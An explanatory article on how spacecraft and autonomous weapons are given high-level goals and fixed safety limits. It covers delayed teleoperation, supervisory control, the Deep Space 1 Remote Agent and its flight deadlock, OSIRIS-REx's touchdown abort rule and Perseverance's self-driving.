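# High-level goals and fixed safety limits in spacecraft and weapons that act without timely human control

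## What it means to give a distant machine goals and limits

Some machines must act before a human can respond to what they encounter. A radio signal takes minutes to reach a rover on Mars, and a missile-defence battery may have only seconds to fire. Engineers usually handle this by having people choose a goal, meaning the result they want, and leaving the steps to the machine. People also set fixed limits, which are rules the machine may not break or change during the mission, whatever its goal. Spacecraft engineers have relied on this approach for decades, mostly with craft that had nobody nearby to hurt. It raises harder questions in an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention in those tasks.

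### Steering with a delay

The simplest case is a person who operates a mechanical arm from far away and sees each movement after a delay. William Ferrell studied this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the engineer Thomas Sheridan supervised his 1964 doctoral thesis. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) reported that most operators worked out the same method on their own. They made a movement, stopped until the picture caught up, and then moved again, a method Ferrell called "move-and-wait".

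His apparatus was a rudimentary gripper that moved in two directions. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work with an arm that followed the operator's arm and hand. Black delayed the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds by running one video tape through two recorders, the first to record and the second to play back. He put the time for a signal to reach the Moon and return by relay satellite at five to six seconds. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from hole to hole and fitted a plate over a peg. Nobody had told them how to cope with the delay, but all three alternated between moving and waiting.

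Each wait cost slightly more than the delay itself, so the time for a task is roughly

T = T₀ + N × D

where T₀ is the time without delay, N the number of waits and D the round-trip delay. Ten waits cost a little over 35 seconds on Black's apparatus. At the distance of Mars, where a round trip takes between 6 and 44 minutes, the same ten waits would take between one hour and more than seven. Precise work suffered most, because it needed the most waits. The operators also had trouble merely holding still: their breathing was enough to shift the control arm while they waited.

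Better displays help somewhat. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes a stick figure of the arm drawn over the delayed picture. It shows at once where a movement should end, which saves several waits. But whatever the display, move-and-wait works only if nothing important happens during the wait, as was the case with Black's blocks, which stayed where they were.

### Supervisory control

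Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed supervisory control for work on the Moon and beyond. A computer-controlled machine at the remote site makes limited decisions of its own, while a human on Earth sets its goals and monitors it. The machine closes the fast control loop, which means that it repeatedly senses and corrects without waiting for instructions. In Sheridan's later account, the human sends goals, constraints, plans and contingencies, and the machine reports its accomplishments and difficulties and sends raw sensor data on request.

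A program from MIT in the late 1970s for taking a nut off a bolt shows how limited those decisions could be. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set level, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned it again. Otherwise, it carried the nut to a box. Because the arm checked the resistance itself, the operator didn't have to specify the number of turns or wait after each one to decide whether to continue.

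Sheridan notes that supervisory control helped even where there was no transmission delay, because a machine can react to an imminent collision or a slipping object faster than its operator can. This matters for weapons, many of which have an operator close by.

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how much a machine should decide, using the case of unmanned underwater vehicles that search for, recover and handle objects. Their ten levels of automation, which became the standard vocabulary, are paraphrased below.

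| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the human vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports |
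| 8 | The computer acts, and reports if the human asks |
| 9 | The computer acts, and itself determines whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without reference to the human |

According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a response to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and its originators never intended it to guide design. Others have used it that way, however. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because its single dimension means that any increase in computer control reduces human control, and argues that designers should seek high levels of both automation and human control. The book also cites a refinement published in 2000 by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This refinement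 is useful for describing weapons such as an air-defence system that searches and classifies with a high level of automation while a person decides whether to fire, a difference that a single number for the whole system would not show.

### The time budget

Whether a human can still control an event depends on a sum. The machine's report takes some time to arrive, the human takes time to understand it and decide, the command has to travel back, and the machine needs time to carry it out. Human control is possible only if

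t(report) + t(decision) + t(command) + t(response) < T(harm)

where T(harm) is the time left, from the moment the machine detects the trouble, until harm becomes unavoidable.

Radio signals take roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. Suppose a rover moves at 4 centimetres per second and its camera picks up a ledge 2 metres ahead. T(harm), the time until it reaches the ledge, is 50 seconds. Even if the operator decides instantly, sending the image to Earth and a command back takes 6 to 44 minutes, during which the rover would travel 14 to 106 metres.

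A missile 40 kilometres away that approaches at 1,500 metres per second arrives in 40,000 ÷ 1,500, or about 27 seconds. The operator sits near the radar, so the signal delay is practically zero, and the time goes to tracking the missile, deciding what to do and intercepting it. If the system needs 5 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 12 seconds to fly out (both figures are assumptions), the operator has about 10 seconds to identify the object and decide. The real window would be shorter, because the defenders want to intercept the missile before it is directly overhead.

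Jamming can also make human control too slow. An enemy who blocks the link removes any upper limit on how long a report or command takes to arrive, so the delay may exceed the time available to respond, however slowly events move. Distance increases the delay, and speed reduces the time available. In each case, the designer must either let the machine decide on board or have somebody decide beforehand. Unlike the distance to Mars, which engineers know years ahead, jamming starts when the enemy chooses.

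*Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020) compares how long communication takes with how quickly events happen around the spacecraft. Communication is slowed by the travel time of light, slow data links, the large images that planners on the ground need, and the hours when a planet's rotation cuts the line of sight. One proposed Mercury lander would go six weeks without contact during the night.

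If people can predict what will happen, they can send a timed list of commands in advance, and the machine doesn't have to make any judgments. The Viking and Mariner missions used such lists. The method fails when the surroundings are uncertain. Deep Impact's projectile hit comet Tempel 1, which is about 7 kilometres across, at 10 kilometres per second. Nobody on Earth could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit beforehand, so the projectile had to navigate by itself. In war, opponents try to be unpredictable, so command lists written in advance are less useful.

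### Goals, limits and safe states

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) treats autonomy as authority that humans delegate within bounds. The bounds can take two forms that are easy to confuse. A fixed limit holds no matter what the machine might gain by breaking it, while a preference is something the machine may give up in exchange for enough of something else.

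Suppose operators ask a rover to collect ten samples before dusk. That is the goal. The rover must never tilt more than 20 degrees or let its battery fall below 30 per cent; those are fixed limits. The operators would also like it to drive as little as possible, to spare the wheels, and this is a preference. A planning program could score each plan as

score = samples − 0.5 × kilometres driven

and discard every plan that breaks a limit. Under this rule extra samples can pay for extra driving. No number of samples can pay for a tilt of 25 degrees.

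Two plans remain. In the first, the rover visits ten different rocks, drives 2 kilometres and scores 10 − 1 = 9. In the second, it scoops up soil ten times without moving and scores 10. The program selects the second plan. The rover meets its goal and stays within every limit, but the day is wasted because the scientists wanted ten different samples and nobody had specified that. They can add a rule that samples must lie 50 metres apart. A limit excludes only the failures that somebody has thought of, so they will probably add the rule after the first wasted day, which is an acceptable way to learn with a rover.

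Even a well-chosen limit works only if the machine can measure the relevant quantity, as a rover can measure its tilt, and something enforces the limit when the planning software is wrong. Engineers sometimes use a run-time monitor for this enforcement, a simple, separately checked program that overrides the more complex controller when it is about to break a limit.

When a machine reaches a limit and nobody answers, the usual solution is a safe state, which the machine can enter and hold without harm until a human responds. Safe states are basic to spacecraft. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes a scale on which even a level 0 craft, which ground controllers command completely, switches itself to a safe mode when it detects an anomaly. Many craft also turn towards the Sun automatically when power runs low. In the time budget, a safe state makes T(harm) very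 long, so a rover that stops 2 metres from the ledge can wait 44 minutes or even a week for advice.

Waiting has drawbacks, however. The Dawn probe reached its first planned orbit around the dwarf planet Ceres 26 days late after four days of missed thrust, as Amini and colleagues recount. They add that a mission could lose the measurements it was sent to make if the spacecraft entered safe mode during a flyby of Jupiter's moon Europa. Some situations have no safe state. A lander halfway down to the surface cannot stop and wait for instructions. If a missile battery holds fire as an unidentified object approaches, the people it defends may die, and if it fires, it may hit a friendly aircraft. A weapon sent out to attack often has a safer option, because not attacking usually leaves the people in its path unharmed, though it may endanger the weapon's own side, depending on the battle.

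### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Discussions of weapons mostly replace the ten levels with three positions. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a human has approved the particular action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and no human can intervene. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications of any kind, uses the same terms. Level 5 of the older scale puts the human in the loop, and level 6, which gives the human a veto, puts the human on the loop. Level 7 doesn't fit any of the three well, because a report after the event lets the human correct the next action but not the one just taken.

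The degree of human control can differ between functions of the same machine. A spacecraft at level 3 of Baker and Phillips's scale handles its own faults without approval but must submit mission plans to the ground and wait for approval. Similarly, a weapon might steer around obstacles unsupervised but still need a person's consent to fire.

Being on the loop also depends on having enough time to intervene. An operator with ten seconds may be able to use a stop button, but a stop command from Earth would reach a moving rover too late to affect its next minute of driving, even if the operator is formally in charge. Even ten seconds help little if the operator simply accepts what the screen shows, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

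Even when humans are out of the loop, they have helped determine the result by choosing the goal and the limits and deciding where and when to switch the machine on. People disagree about how far such advance choices suffice for a weapon. Much of the disagreement concerns "meaningful human control", the proposed standard that humans must understand and influence each use of force enough to answer for it.

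### The basic rules of the law of armed conflict

Some of the limits on weapons come from law rather than engineering. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, contains three rules on attacks that bear directly on machines.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
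- Precautions: those who plan or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and must call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

Distinction looks most like a fixed limit, since no military gain justifies an exception to it, but it is much harder to program than a maximum tilt. A weapon's sensors detect a target profile, the characteristics of heat, shape or radar reflection that the weapon treats as marking a target. They do not measure a person's legal status. For example, surrendering gives a soldier legal protection but does not change the soldier's temperature.

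Proportionality is a different sort of rule because it requires someone to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage in each case. The two have no common unit, so there is no obvious equivalent of the 0.5 in the rover's score. The duty to take precautions continues during the attack. If a bus drives up to the target after launch and the link is down, the people who launched the weapon cannot call it off, so any check for the bus has to happen on board the weapon.

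## Deep Space 1, a spacecraft commanded by goals

In May 1999 NASA let a program called the Remote Agent run the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Operators sent it goals, and the program worked out the commands on board. Deep Space 1 had left Earth in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. By the time of the experiment it was about 96 million kilometers away (Muscettola 2000), and a signal took a little over five minutes each way. An ordinary cruise seldom needs a faster reaction than that, so the engineers could test the method before any mission depended on it.

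### Sequences and goals

Most spacecraft follow a timed list of commands, called a sequence, which a ground team checks against the operating rules before sending it. Viking and Mariner used such sequences, and Earth observation satellites work the same way. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) reports that one sequence can hold thousands of instructions and that the ground can typically upload new instructions only four to eight times a day.

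A sequence for one navigation picture might have the spacecraft turn to the asteroid at 14:00, switch on the camera at 14:40, take four exposures at 14:45, and turn back at 15:00. The sequence doesn't include what the commands are for. If the turn takes ten minutes longer than planned, a simple sequencer still takes pictures of the wrong patch of sky at 14:45.

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists two goals for the Remote Agent over the whole experiment: an hour of navigation work every day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. The second goal includes a limit. Operators could edit the goals from Earth, but the software did much of the work that *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* (Pell, Sawyer and colleagues) describes as normally reserved for human operators, such as choosing activities, putting them in order, analysing the state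 of the craft and recovering from failures.

The project could hand over control in stages, because the same software could run a conventional command script, carry out a plan that people had prepared on the ground, or do the planning itself.

### From a goal to a camera command

Deep Space 1 found its position by photographing asteroids with known orbits. A module called the mission manager selected the goals for the next few days, including navigation, and passed them to the planner. In the planner's model of the spacecraft, navigation required pictures of asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for suitable ones and added a task to photograph each. The model also required the camera to point at its target throughout each task, so the planner added a turn if the craft was pointing elsewhere.

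A finished plan held 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on the spacecraft's processor. That is far longer than a radio signal's round trip to Earth, so the planner could not handle anything urgent, and two other programs did that instead.

The executive broke each task into commands. It treated a goal as a state to maintain over a period. If a task needed the camera on from 14:40 to 15:00 and the camera went off at 14:50, the executive tried to switch it on again. A timed sequence would have sent the "on" command only once.

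The second, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. Its model listed the possible conditions of every component. A switch, for example, could be on, off, stuck on, stuck off or "unknown". After each command, Livingstone compared the sensor readings with those the model predicted. If the executive switched a device off and the current sensor still read 0.3 amperes, either the switch was still on or the sensor was wrong. Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of conditions that fitted all the readings, then for the simplest repair, which might be to send the command again. The "unknown" condition covered failures that nobody had foreseen.

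Repairing one system could disrupt another. The engine's steering and the solar panels' steering shared one electronics board, so switching that board off and on to fix the engine meant temporarily losing control of the panels. A recovery therefore had to be compatible with whatever else the plan required at that moment.

If Livingstone ran out of repairs, the executive discarded the plan, put the craft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan that accounted for the broken part. The craft stayed in standby while the planner worked.

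### Flight rules as constraints

Engineers write flight rules to keep a spacecraft out of trouble. The rules forbid, for example, turning during a communication session or taking pictures while the engine is thrusting. Traditionally, people check a command sequence against these rules after it is written. In the Remote Agent, the rules were part of the model that the planner used to build its plans.

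Jónsson, Morris and colleagues (2000), in *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, describe a plan as a set of parallel timelines, one for each thing that changes, such as the engine or the direction in which the craft points. Intervals fill each timeline, and the rules link the intervals. The rule for thrusting, put into ordinary notation, looks like this. If the engine thrusts towards heading h from time s to time e, then

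- the craft points steadily at h from some time s′ to some time e′, with s′ ≤ s and e ≤ e′;
- the engine is in standby immediately before s and immediately after e;
- the thrust adds 2,416 watts to the power in use, and the total never exceeds what the solar panels supply.

A plan might schedule thrust from 15:00 to 21:00 and a navigation picture at 18:00 that requires the craft to turn away. Steady pointing would then end by 18:00, before the thrust does, which violates e ≤ e′ and makes the plan illegal. The planner has to move the picture or split the thrust into two periods, however valuable the picture may be. The planner could drop goals, though not rules, so when there was time to photograph only some of the asteroids, it dropped those with the lowest priority.

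Only people could change the rules, and towards the end they were very reluctant to. Every change to the model meant repeating the tests. From January 1999 a board voted on each proposed software change, and it rejected six of the last ten. Leaving a known bug alone and arranging the experiment to avoid it often seemed safer than fixing it.

Individually sensible rules could still combine badly. Testers had assumed that a turn took at most 20 minutes, but some real turns took over an hour. In the last months before the flight, the planner repeatedly failed to find a legal plan in the time allowed. These failures broke no rules, but without a plan no work got done. A new plan might become necessary at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day run, and the team could not test them all. They identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change, ran 88 cases on and around them, and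 estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of all starting times.

### The flight

The team had prepared a 12-hour trial without onboard planning and a full six-day test. In March 1999 the project's managers ruled out switching the camera off because they worried about its temperature. They also limited thrusting to about 12 hours. The team compressed the test into two days.

Because a real fault might not occur, the experimenters fed the agent false sensor readings that imitated three faults. In the first, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. The agent was to try again to turn it off, conclude that the switch had failed, and make a new plan that left the camera running. In the second, a device stopped communicating over the data bus and needed a reset. In the third, a thruster valve was stuck closed. Livingstone could infer from the craft's drift in attitude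 that one of two valves had failed, but not which. The same change of control mode worked for either valve, so identifying the failed one was unnecessary.

The older flight software still handled safety. A single command, sent from Earth or by the craft's ordinary fault protection, would shut the agent down. The engineers set the agent's fault thresholds slightly lower than those of the fault protection, so the agent could try a repair first but lost control of the craft if it took too long. NASA might have lost the spacecraft through an error, but nobody was near enough to be hurt.

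The run began on the morning of 17 May. The agent planned, dealt with the camera fault, replanned, photographed asteroids and started the engine. At about seven the next morning, the ground team noticed that the agent had not commanded the engine to stop.

### The deadlock

The executive ran many threads, which are parts of a program that take turns running on one processor. A thread with nothing to do waits until another thread signals an event. Two of these threads were each waiting for an event that only the other could signal.

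In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain how this can happen. Their example is a closely related piece of the executive, a watchdog thread that checks whether the craft is still in the state that the running tasks depend on. A counter goes up by one with every event.

1. The watchdog reads the counter, finds that nothing has happened since its last check, and is about to go to sleep.
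2. Before it does so, the processor switches to another thread. That thread records a change and signals an event. The counter goes up, but the signal wakes nobody, because the watchdog is not yet asleep.
3. The processor returns to the watchdog, which doesn't read the counter again. It goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has already passed.

The fix is to put the check and the sleep in a single "critical section", a stretch of code that the processor may not interrupt. The flight code had no critical section at the corresponding point.

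The gap between the two steps is so short that the wrong thread almost never runs between them. In flight this happened within a day, although it had not happened once in thousands of opportunities on the ground, according to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*.

The plan was correct and contained the right time to stop the engine, but the executive, the program that had to carry it out, had frozen. The planner's constraints applied only to the plan, not to its execution. The ordinary fault protection did not stop the engine either, presumably because nothing it monitored was out of range. No separate run-time monitor enforced the thrust limit by shutting off the engine when the executive failed to.

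The ground team used the executive's low-level commands, which still worked, to collect information, then ended the run with about 70 per cent of the test objectives met. They found the cause by late afternoon and soon had a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, they designed and tested a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. The project accepted the new run but rejected the patch because it had been tested too little. The known bug was very unlikely to recur within six hours, but nobody could be as sure that the patch would not cause an error.

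During the second run, on 21 May, a message about the engine's state was lost on its way to the agent, which left the agent with the wrong picture of the engine. This did no damage, and the run continued. In June the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operated the craft, announced complete success in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). The claim is accurate, but the objectives were a list of abilities, such as replanning after a failure, that the agent had to demonstrate only once each. Two short runs, one of which ended in a deadlock, can't establish how often such an agent would fail in a year.

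Two years before the deadlock, colleagues had found the same mistake elsewhere in the executive. In 1997 Havelund's group examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that tries every order in which threads can interleave, including very unlikely ones. They spent six weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and each search then took no more than 20 seconds. They found five errors, four of them in the timing between threads. One of these was the watchdog's missed signal, for which they recommended a critical section. The same mistake remained in a part of the executive they had not modelled, and it was still there when the spacecraft flew.

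After the flight, Havelund's group made a second attempt, this time on the code that had failed, without talking to the people who had debugged it. They found a suspicious passage by reading the code and confirmed the error with a model checker. This is good evidence that the method works on the kind of fault that testing misses. But somebody has to choose which code to model, and the checker examines only a simplified version of it. Havelund and colleagues concede that their hand-made simplifications could have hidden other errors.

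### Safe mode, and when to switch it off

Fault protection is the software that detects dangerous conditions and responds without instructions. Its last resort is safe mode. On the observation satellite that Mussot and colleagues describe, safe mode interrupts the plan, shuts down everything inessential and turns the solar panels to the Sun. The satellite then waits for experts, and getting it back to work takes hours to days.

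Deep Space 1 went into safe mode on 6 May, just before the experiment, and the team took about a week to recover it. With an asteroid encounter due in July, the project then cut the Remote Agent's slot from three weeks to one and dropped the 12-hour trial run.

New Horizons came closer to a serious loss. On 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto, its main computer became overloaded while compressing pictures and storing the commands for the flyby at the same time. The craft switched to its backup computer, went into safe mode and was out of contact for over an hour. A signal took about nine hours to travel to the craft and back, during which the craft covered some 450,000 kilometres. The team restored normal operation by 7 July and lost a few days of distant observations. On 14 July, the same pause would have made them miss the close-up pictures, with no second pass. They had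 therefore planned for the craft to respond to a fault during the flyby by resetting and rejoining its timeline instead of stopping to contact Earth.

An orbit insertion leaves even less room for error. When Cassini reached Saturn in the summer of 2004, it had to fire its engine for about 96 minutes to enter orbit, and its signals took 84 minutes to reach Earth. If it had shut down halfway and waited for advice, it would have flown past Saturn. Engineers therefore design such sequences to continue through faults, and Cassini had a second main engine in case the first one failed. Bernard and colleagues, writing before the arrival, note that missions traditionally designed only critical sequences this way, because of the cost of analysing them. One aim of the Remote Agent was to make it affordable to continue through faults during the rest of a mission.

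So the right response to a fault can reverse within a single flight. On Cassini, people made that change deliberately, for a period they could calculate years ahead from the laws of motion. A missile battery's operators can't know in advance exactly when holding fire will become more dangerous than firing.

### Goal-based operation in 2025 and 2026

The Remote Agent did not become the normal way to control spacecraft. Mussot and colleagues wrote in 2020 that ground controllers still commanded most satellites entirely. In the same year, Amini and colleagues complained that NASA's large missions did not regularly use even autonomous functions already proven in flight, and they blamed much of this on institutional culture.

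Delegation of single functions to software has spread. Scientists tell the Curiosity rover what kind of rock interests them, and software picks the target for its laser. Amini and colleagues report that it hit the preferred kind of outcrop 93 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for blind aiming. They also report a trial on Earth in which operators gave a rover the intent of a whole campaign instead of command sequences, and the rover needed 80 per cent fewer working days to finish.

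Tests in 2025 followed the same pattern. In July, JPL reported that a small satellite, CogniSAT-6, had looked ahead along its orbit, detected clouds and chosen where to point its instrument, all in under 90 seconds. In December, the Perseverance rover team let a generative AI model choose the waypoints for two drives on Mars, a job human planners normally do, and ran the commands through a simulation before sending them. That planning took place on Earth, so the drives were closer to the Remote Agent's cautious setting, in which the craft carries out a plan made on the ground.

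Mussot and colleagues propose a compromise for satellites. The ground would send one high-level instruction, such as "download this image", and the satellite would expand it into as many as eleven timed commands. A small separate program would then accept or reject the whole sequence. For instance, it would reject a sequence that switched on the radio's modulator while the amplifier was off, or started imaging while the satellite pointed at the Sun. They care most about proving that this program never passes a dangerous sequence, even if it sometimes rejects a harmless one. Engineers could then replace the planning software without proving all of it safe again. On Deep Space 1, by contrast, the rules and the planner were parts of the same agent.

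### How operators reconstruct a decision

Operators who send a spacecraft goals cannot tell from their own command list what actions it will take. Within hours of the Remote Agent's start, its planner was backtracking far more than it had in rehearsal, and nobody knew why. The team had an identical planner on the ground and a simple graph of how each search progressed, so they could see where the two diverged. They later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that did not match the copy on the ground, which meant the same software was solving a slightly different problem. To replay a decision, people need the exact inputs as well as the program.

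The agent also sent a stream of short reports about its activity, averaging only ten bits per second. When the deadlock occurred, the team could quickly tell from these reports that the agent was still running, had not abandoned its plan and had not merely failed to send one command, so the execution of the plan must have stalled. Another display, which showed the plan's progress, was sometimes misleading because its designers had not allowed for lost packets.

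In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) used an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton to work out what a regular operations team would need. Scientists would send more goals than the craft could achieve, ranked by priority. Before sending them, the team would simulate many possible outcomes and adjust any goals that led to bad ones. Afterwards, operators would compare each decision the craft had made with the goals they had sent, the craft's condition and what it had detected around it.

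If the map of Triton comes back with a gap, the craft may have broken off to photograph a plume of gas, the camera may have reset itself, or that strip may have ranked too low. The gap looks the same in each case, but only the camera reset calls for a repair. Castano and colleagues tried mock-ups of their displays on JPL operators and found them suitable, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than use on a real mission. They also warn that autonomy can hide problems. If a craft replans around a failing camera, it may still return nearly everything the scientists asked for, leaving nobody much reason to look for the fault.

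## OSIRIS-REx and Perseverance, which judge hazards on their own

Deep Space 1 flew through empty space, and its rules mostly concerned its own equipment. A craft that touches an asteroid or drives across Mars also has to avoid boulders, slopes and soft sand that nobody has seen up close. Two NASA missions left much of the judgement about such hazards to software. OSIRIS-REx took a sample from the asteroid Bennu in October 2020, and the rover Perseverance has been exploring Mars since landing in February 2021. An error could destroy either machine, but no people were close enough to be hurt.

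### Finding a position from pictures

Engineers designed OSIRIS-REx to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point. When the craft reached the asteroid Bennu in December 2018, they found the surface much rockier than expected. According to Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, the largest hazard-free patches were no more than 8 metres in radius. The original plan relied on lidar, a laser instrument that measures distance to the ground well but does not directly measure sideways position. The team therefore switched to Natural Feature Tracking, a camera-based system they had developed as a backup.

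*Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* (Norman, Miller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system works. Before the descent, people on Earth built digital models of the terrain and stored a catalogue of recognisable features on board. During the descent, the software repeated a cycle.

1. From its current estimate of the craft's position, it drew a picture of how each stored feature should look.
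2. It compared these drawings with the latest camera image and found where each one fitted best.
3. It used the differences to correct its estimate. If every feature appeared two metres to the left of its expected place, the craft was probably two metres to the right of its estimated position.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements with a prediction of motion, merged these corrections into estimates of position and speed, each with a stated uncertainty.

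### The last 125 metres

A signal took about 18 minutes to travel between Bennu and Earth, according to We Report Space's *OSIRIS-REx To Attempt TAG of Asteroid Bennu* (2020). The mission's timeline, in OSIRIS-REx's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020), has the craft leaving its orbit more than four hours before contact and reaching a point called Checkpoint, 125 metres above the site, 22 minutes before contact. A picture sent to Earth from there would have arrived four minutes before contact, and an instant reply would have reached the craft 14 minutes after contact, too late to be of use.

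At Checkpoint the software compared the craft's actual path with the planned one and adjusted the next two engine burns. The first sent the craft down towards the site. The second, about ten minutes later at a height of 50 metres, matched its sideways speed to the rotation of the surface. The craft then fell freely and was due to touch the ground at 10 centimetres per second.

Until Checkpoint, the craft was on a path that would have missed the asteroid if the next burn had failed. After the burn, it would hit the surface unless it acted, so it needed a way to break off the descent by itself. Its last chance to do so came 5 metres above the surface, about 50 seconds before contact.

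### The decision to continue or back away

The craft could tip by up to 25 degrees when it touched the ground, so a boulder beside the contact point was dangerous even if the sampling arm missed it. People on Earth made a map of these hazards and sent it to the craft before the attempt. At 5 metres, the software predicted the contact point and calculated

P(unsafe) = sum of P(contact in cell) over all hazardous cells of the map

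If the result exceeded a set threshold, the craft would fire its thrusters and leave.

Berry and colleagues expected the predicted contact point to be accurate to 1.27 metres at three standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.42 metres. If the error follows a bell curve and the edge of a large boulder lies 1 metre from the predicted point, the chance of touching down on the boulder's side of that edge is about 0.9 per cent. If the edge is half a metre away, the chance rises to about 12 per cent. With an invented threshold of 5 per cent, the craft would continue in the first case and back away in the second.

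In their planning, Berry and colleagues chose thresholds that kept the total probability of unsafe contact at each site to 0.5 per cent, half what the mission's requirements allowed. That total covered everywhere the craft might come down, so the threshold for a single predicted contact could be higher. The team could adjust the setting and planned to choose its final value just before the attempt.

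This limit is of a different kind from Deep Space 1's flight rules, which no legal plan could break. It allows a small chance of disaster because a chance of zero would have kept the craft away from Bennu altogether. Berry and colleagues put the trade-off in one line:

P(success) = 1 − P(back away) − P(unsafe contact)

A stricter threshold makes the last term smaller and the middle term larger. Some safe spots on their maps would trigger a retreat because a hazard lay close by, and some hazards were too small to trigger one. The software applied a rule that people had set by deciding how many lost samples would be as bad as one lost spacecraft.

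Aborting the descent was safe for OSIRIS-REx but might have ruined the sampling site. *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG*, by Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues, describes a 2020 argument over whether to skip the second of two rehearsals. Some of the team wanted to go straight to the surface, with the automatic abort as a safeguard. Others pointed out that an abort at 5 metres could blast the site with thruster exhaust and force a move to the backup site. The mission's leaders held the rehearsal in August and postponed the sampling attempt to October.

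On 20 October the software calculated a zero per cent chance of unsafe contact, so the craft continued and touched down within 1 metre of the target. Norman and colleagues report that the contact came 3.5 centimetres and 1.4 seconds from the software's prediction. This is strong evidence that the position estimates were good, but much weaker evidence about the abort, which was never triggered.

### From a destination to a path on Mars

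OSIRIS-REx needed its hazard map once, for a site that people had studied for months. Perseverance crosses new ground on almost every drive, so it has to make much of its map on the way. Its self-driving software, AutoNav, takes pictures as the rover moves and builds a three-dimensional map of the ground ahead. People choose the waypoints and AutoNav finds the route between them, as Popular Science's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record* explains.

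The software can detect obstacles up to about 15 metres ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) reports that the rover covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes on its longest day of driving. At that average speed, it would reach a rock 15 metres away in less than ten minutes. Even when Mars is closest, the six-minute round trip for signals would leave an operator only three or four minutes to study the picture and reply, and most of the time the planets are too far apart to allow even that.

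An example with simplified limits shows how they shape the path. Suppose the rover's body rides 60 centimetres above flat ground, must keep 30 centimetres of clearance and must not tilt more than 20 degrees. The waypoint is straight ahead, beyond a 35-centimetre rock.

- Driving straight over the rock would leave 25 centimetres of clearance, so the software rejects that path.
- A curve to the left crosses a slope that would tilt the rover by 22 degrees, so that path goes too.
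- A curve to the right adds 3 metres, with a tilt of 8 degrees and nothing high underneath. The rover takes it.

As the rover moves, new pictures fill in the map and the software repeats the check. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* shows a real drive in which the rover steered around a rock of the same height and the software marked potentially hazardous paths.

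Operators can also limit where the rover drives. A keep-out zone forbids an area that somebody has recognised as dangerous, so if people forget to mark a sand pit, the rover may drive into it. The map of one December 2025 drive in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* instead shows "keep-in zones", outside which the software may not choose a route. These automatically forbid ground that nobody has considered, but they don't exclude a hazard that people missed inside a zone.

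The rover stops when it arrives, runs out of driving time, or has no permitted path left. In the example, the last would happen if the right-hand curve went outside the keep-in zone. Rover drivers also set limits that end a drive if the rover measures too much tilt or its wheels slip too far. The rover loses little but time by stopping on firm ground, so these limits can be cautious.

A drive in September 2021 shows how the work is divided. According to Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, the rover built its first terrain map over the opening 8 metres, then drove 167 metres on AutoNav. It stopped because time ran out. The rover's longest journey without human review is about 700 metres.

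Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* reports that by October 2026 Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, a record for another world, and had used AutoNav for about 90 per cent of that distance. The older rovers Spirit and Opportunity used an earlier version for about 5 per cent of theirs. The 90 per cent figure measures only steering. People still decide where the rover goes and which ground it may cross.

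### Two drives planned by a language model

Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, chose the waypoints for the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. JPL's engineers used it on Earth, and the rover received ordinary drive commands, much like those from a human planner.

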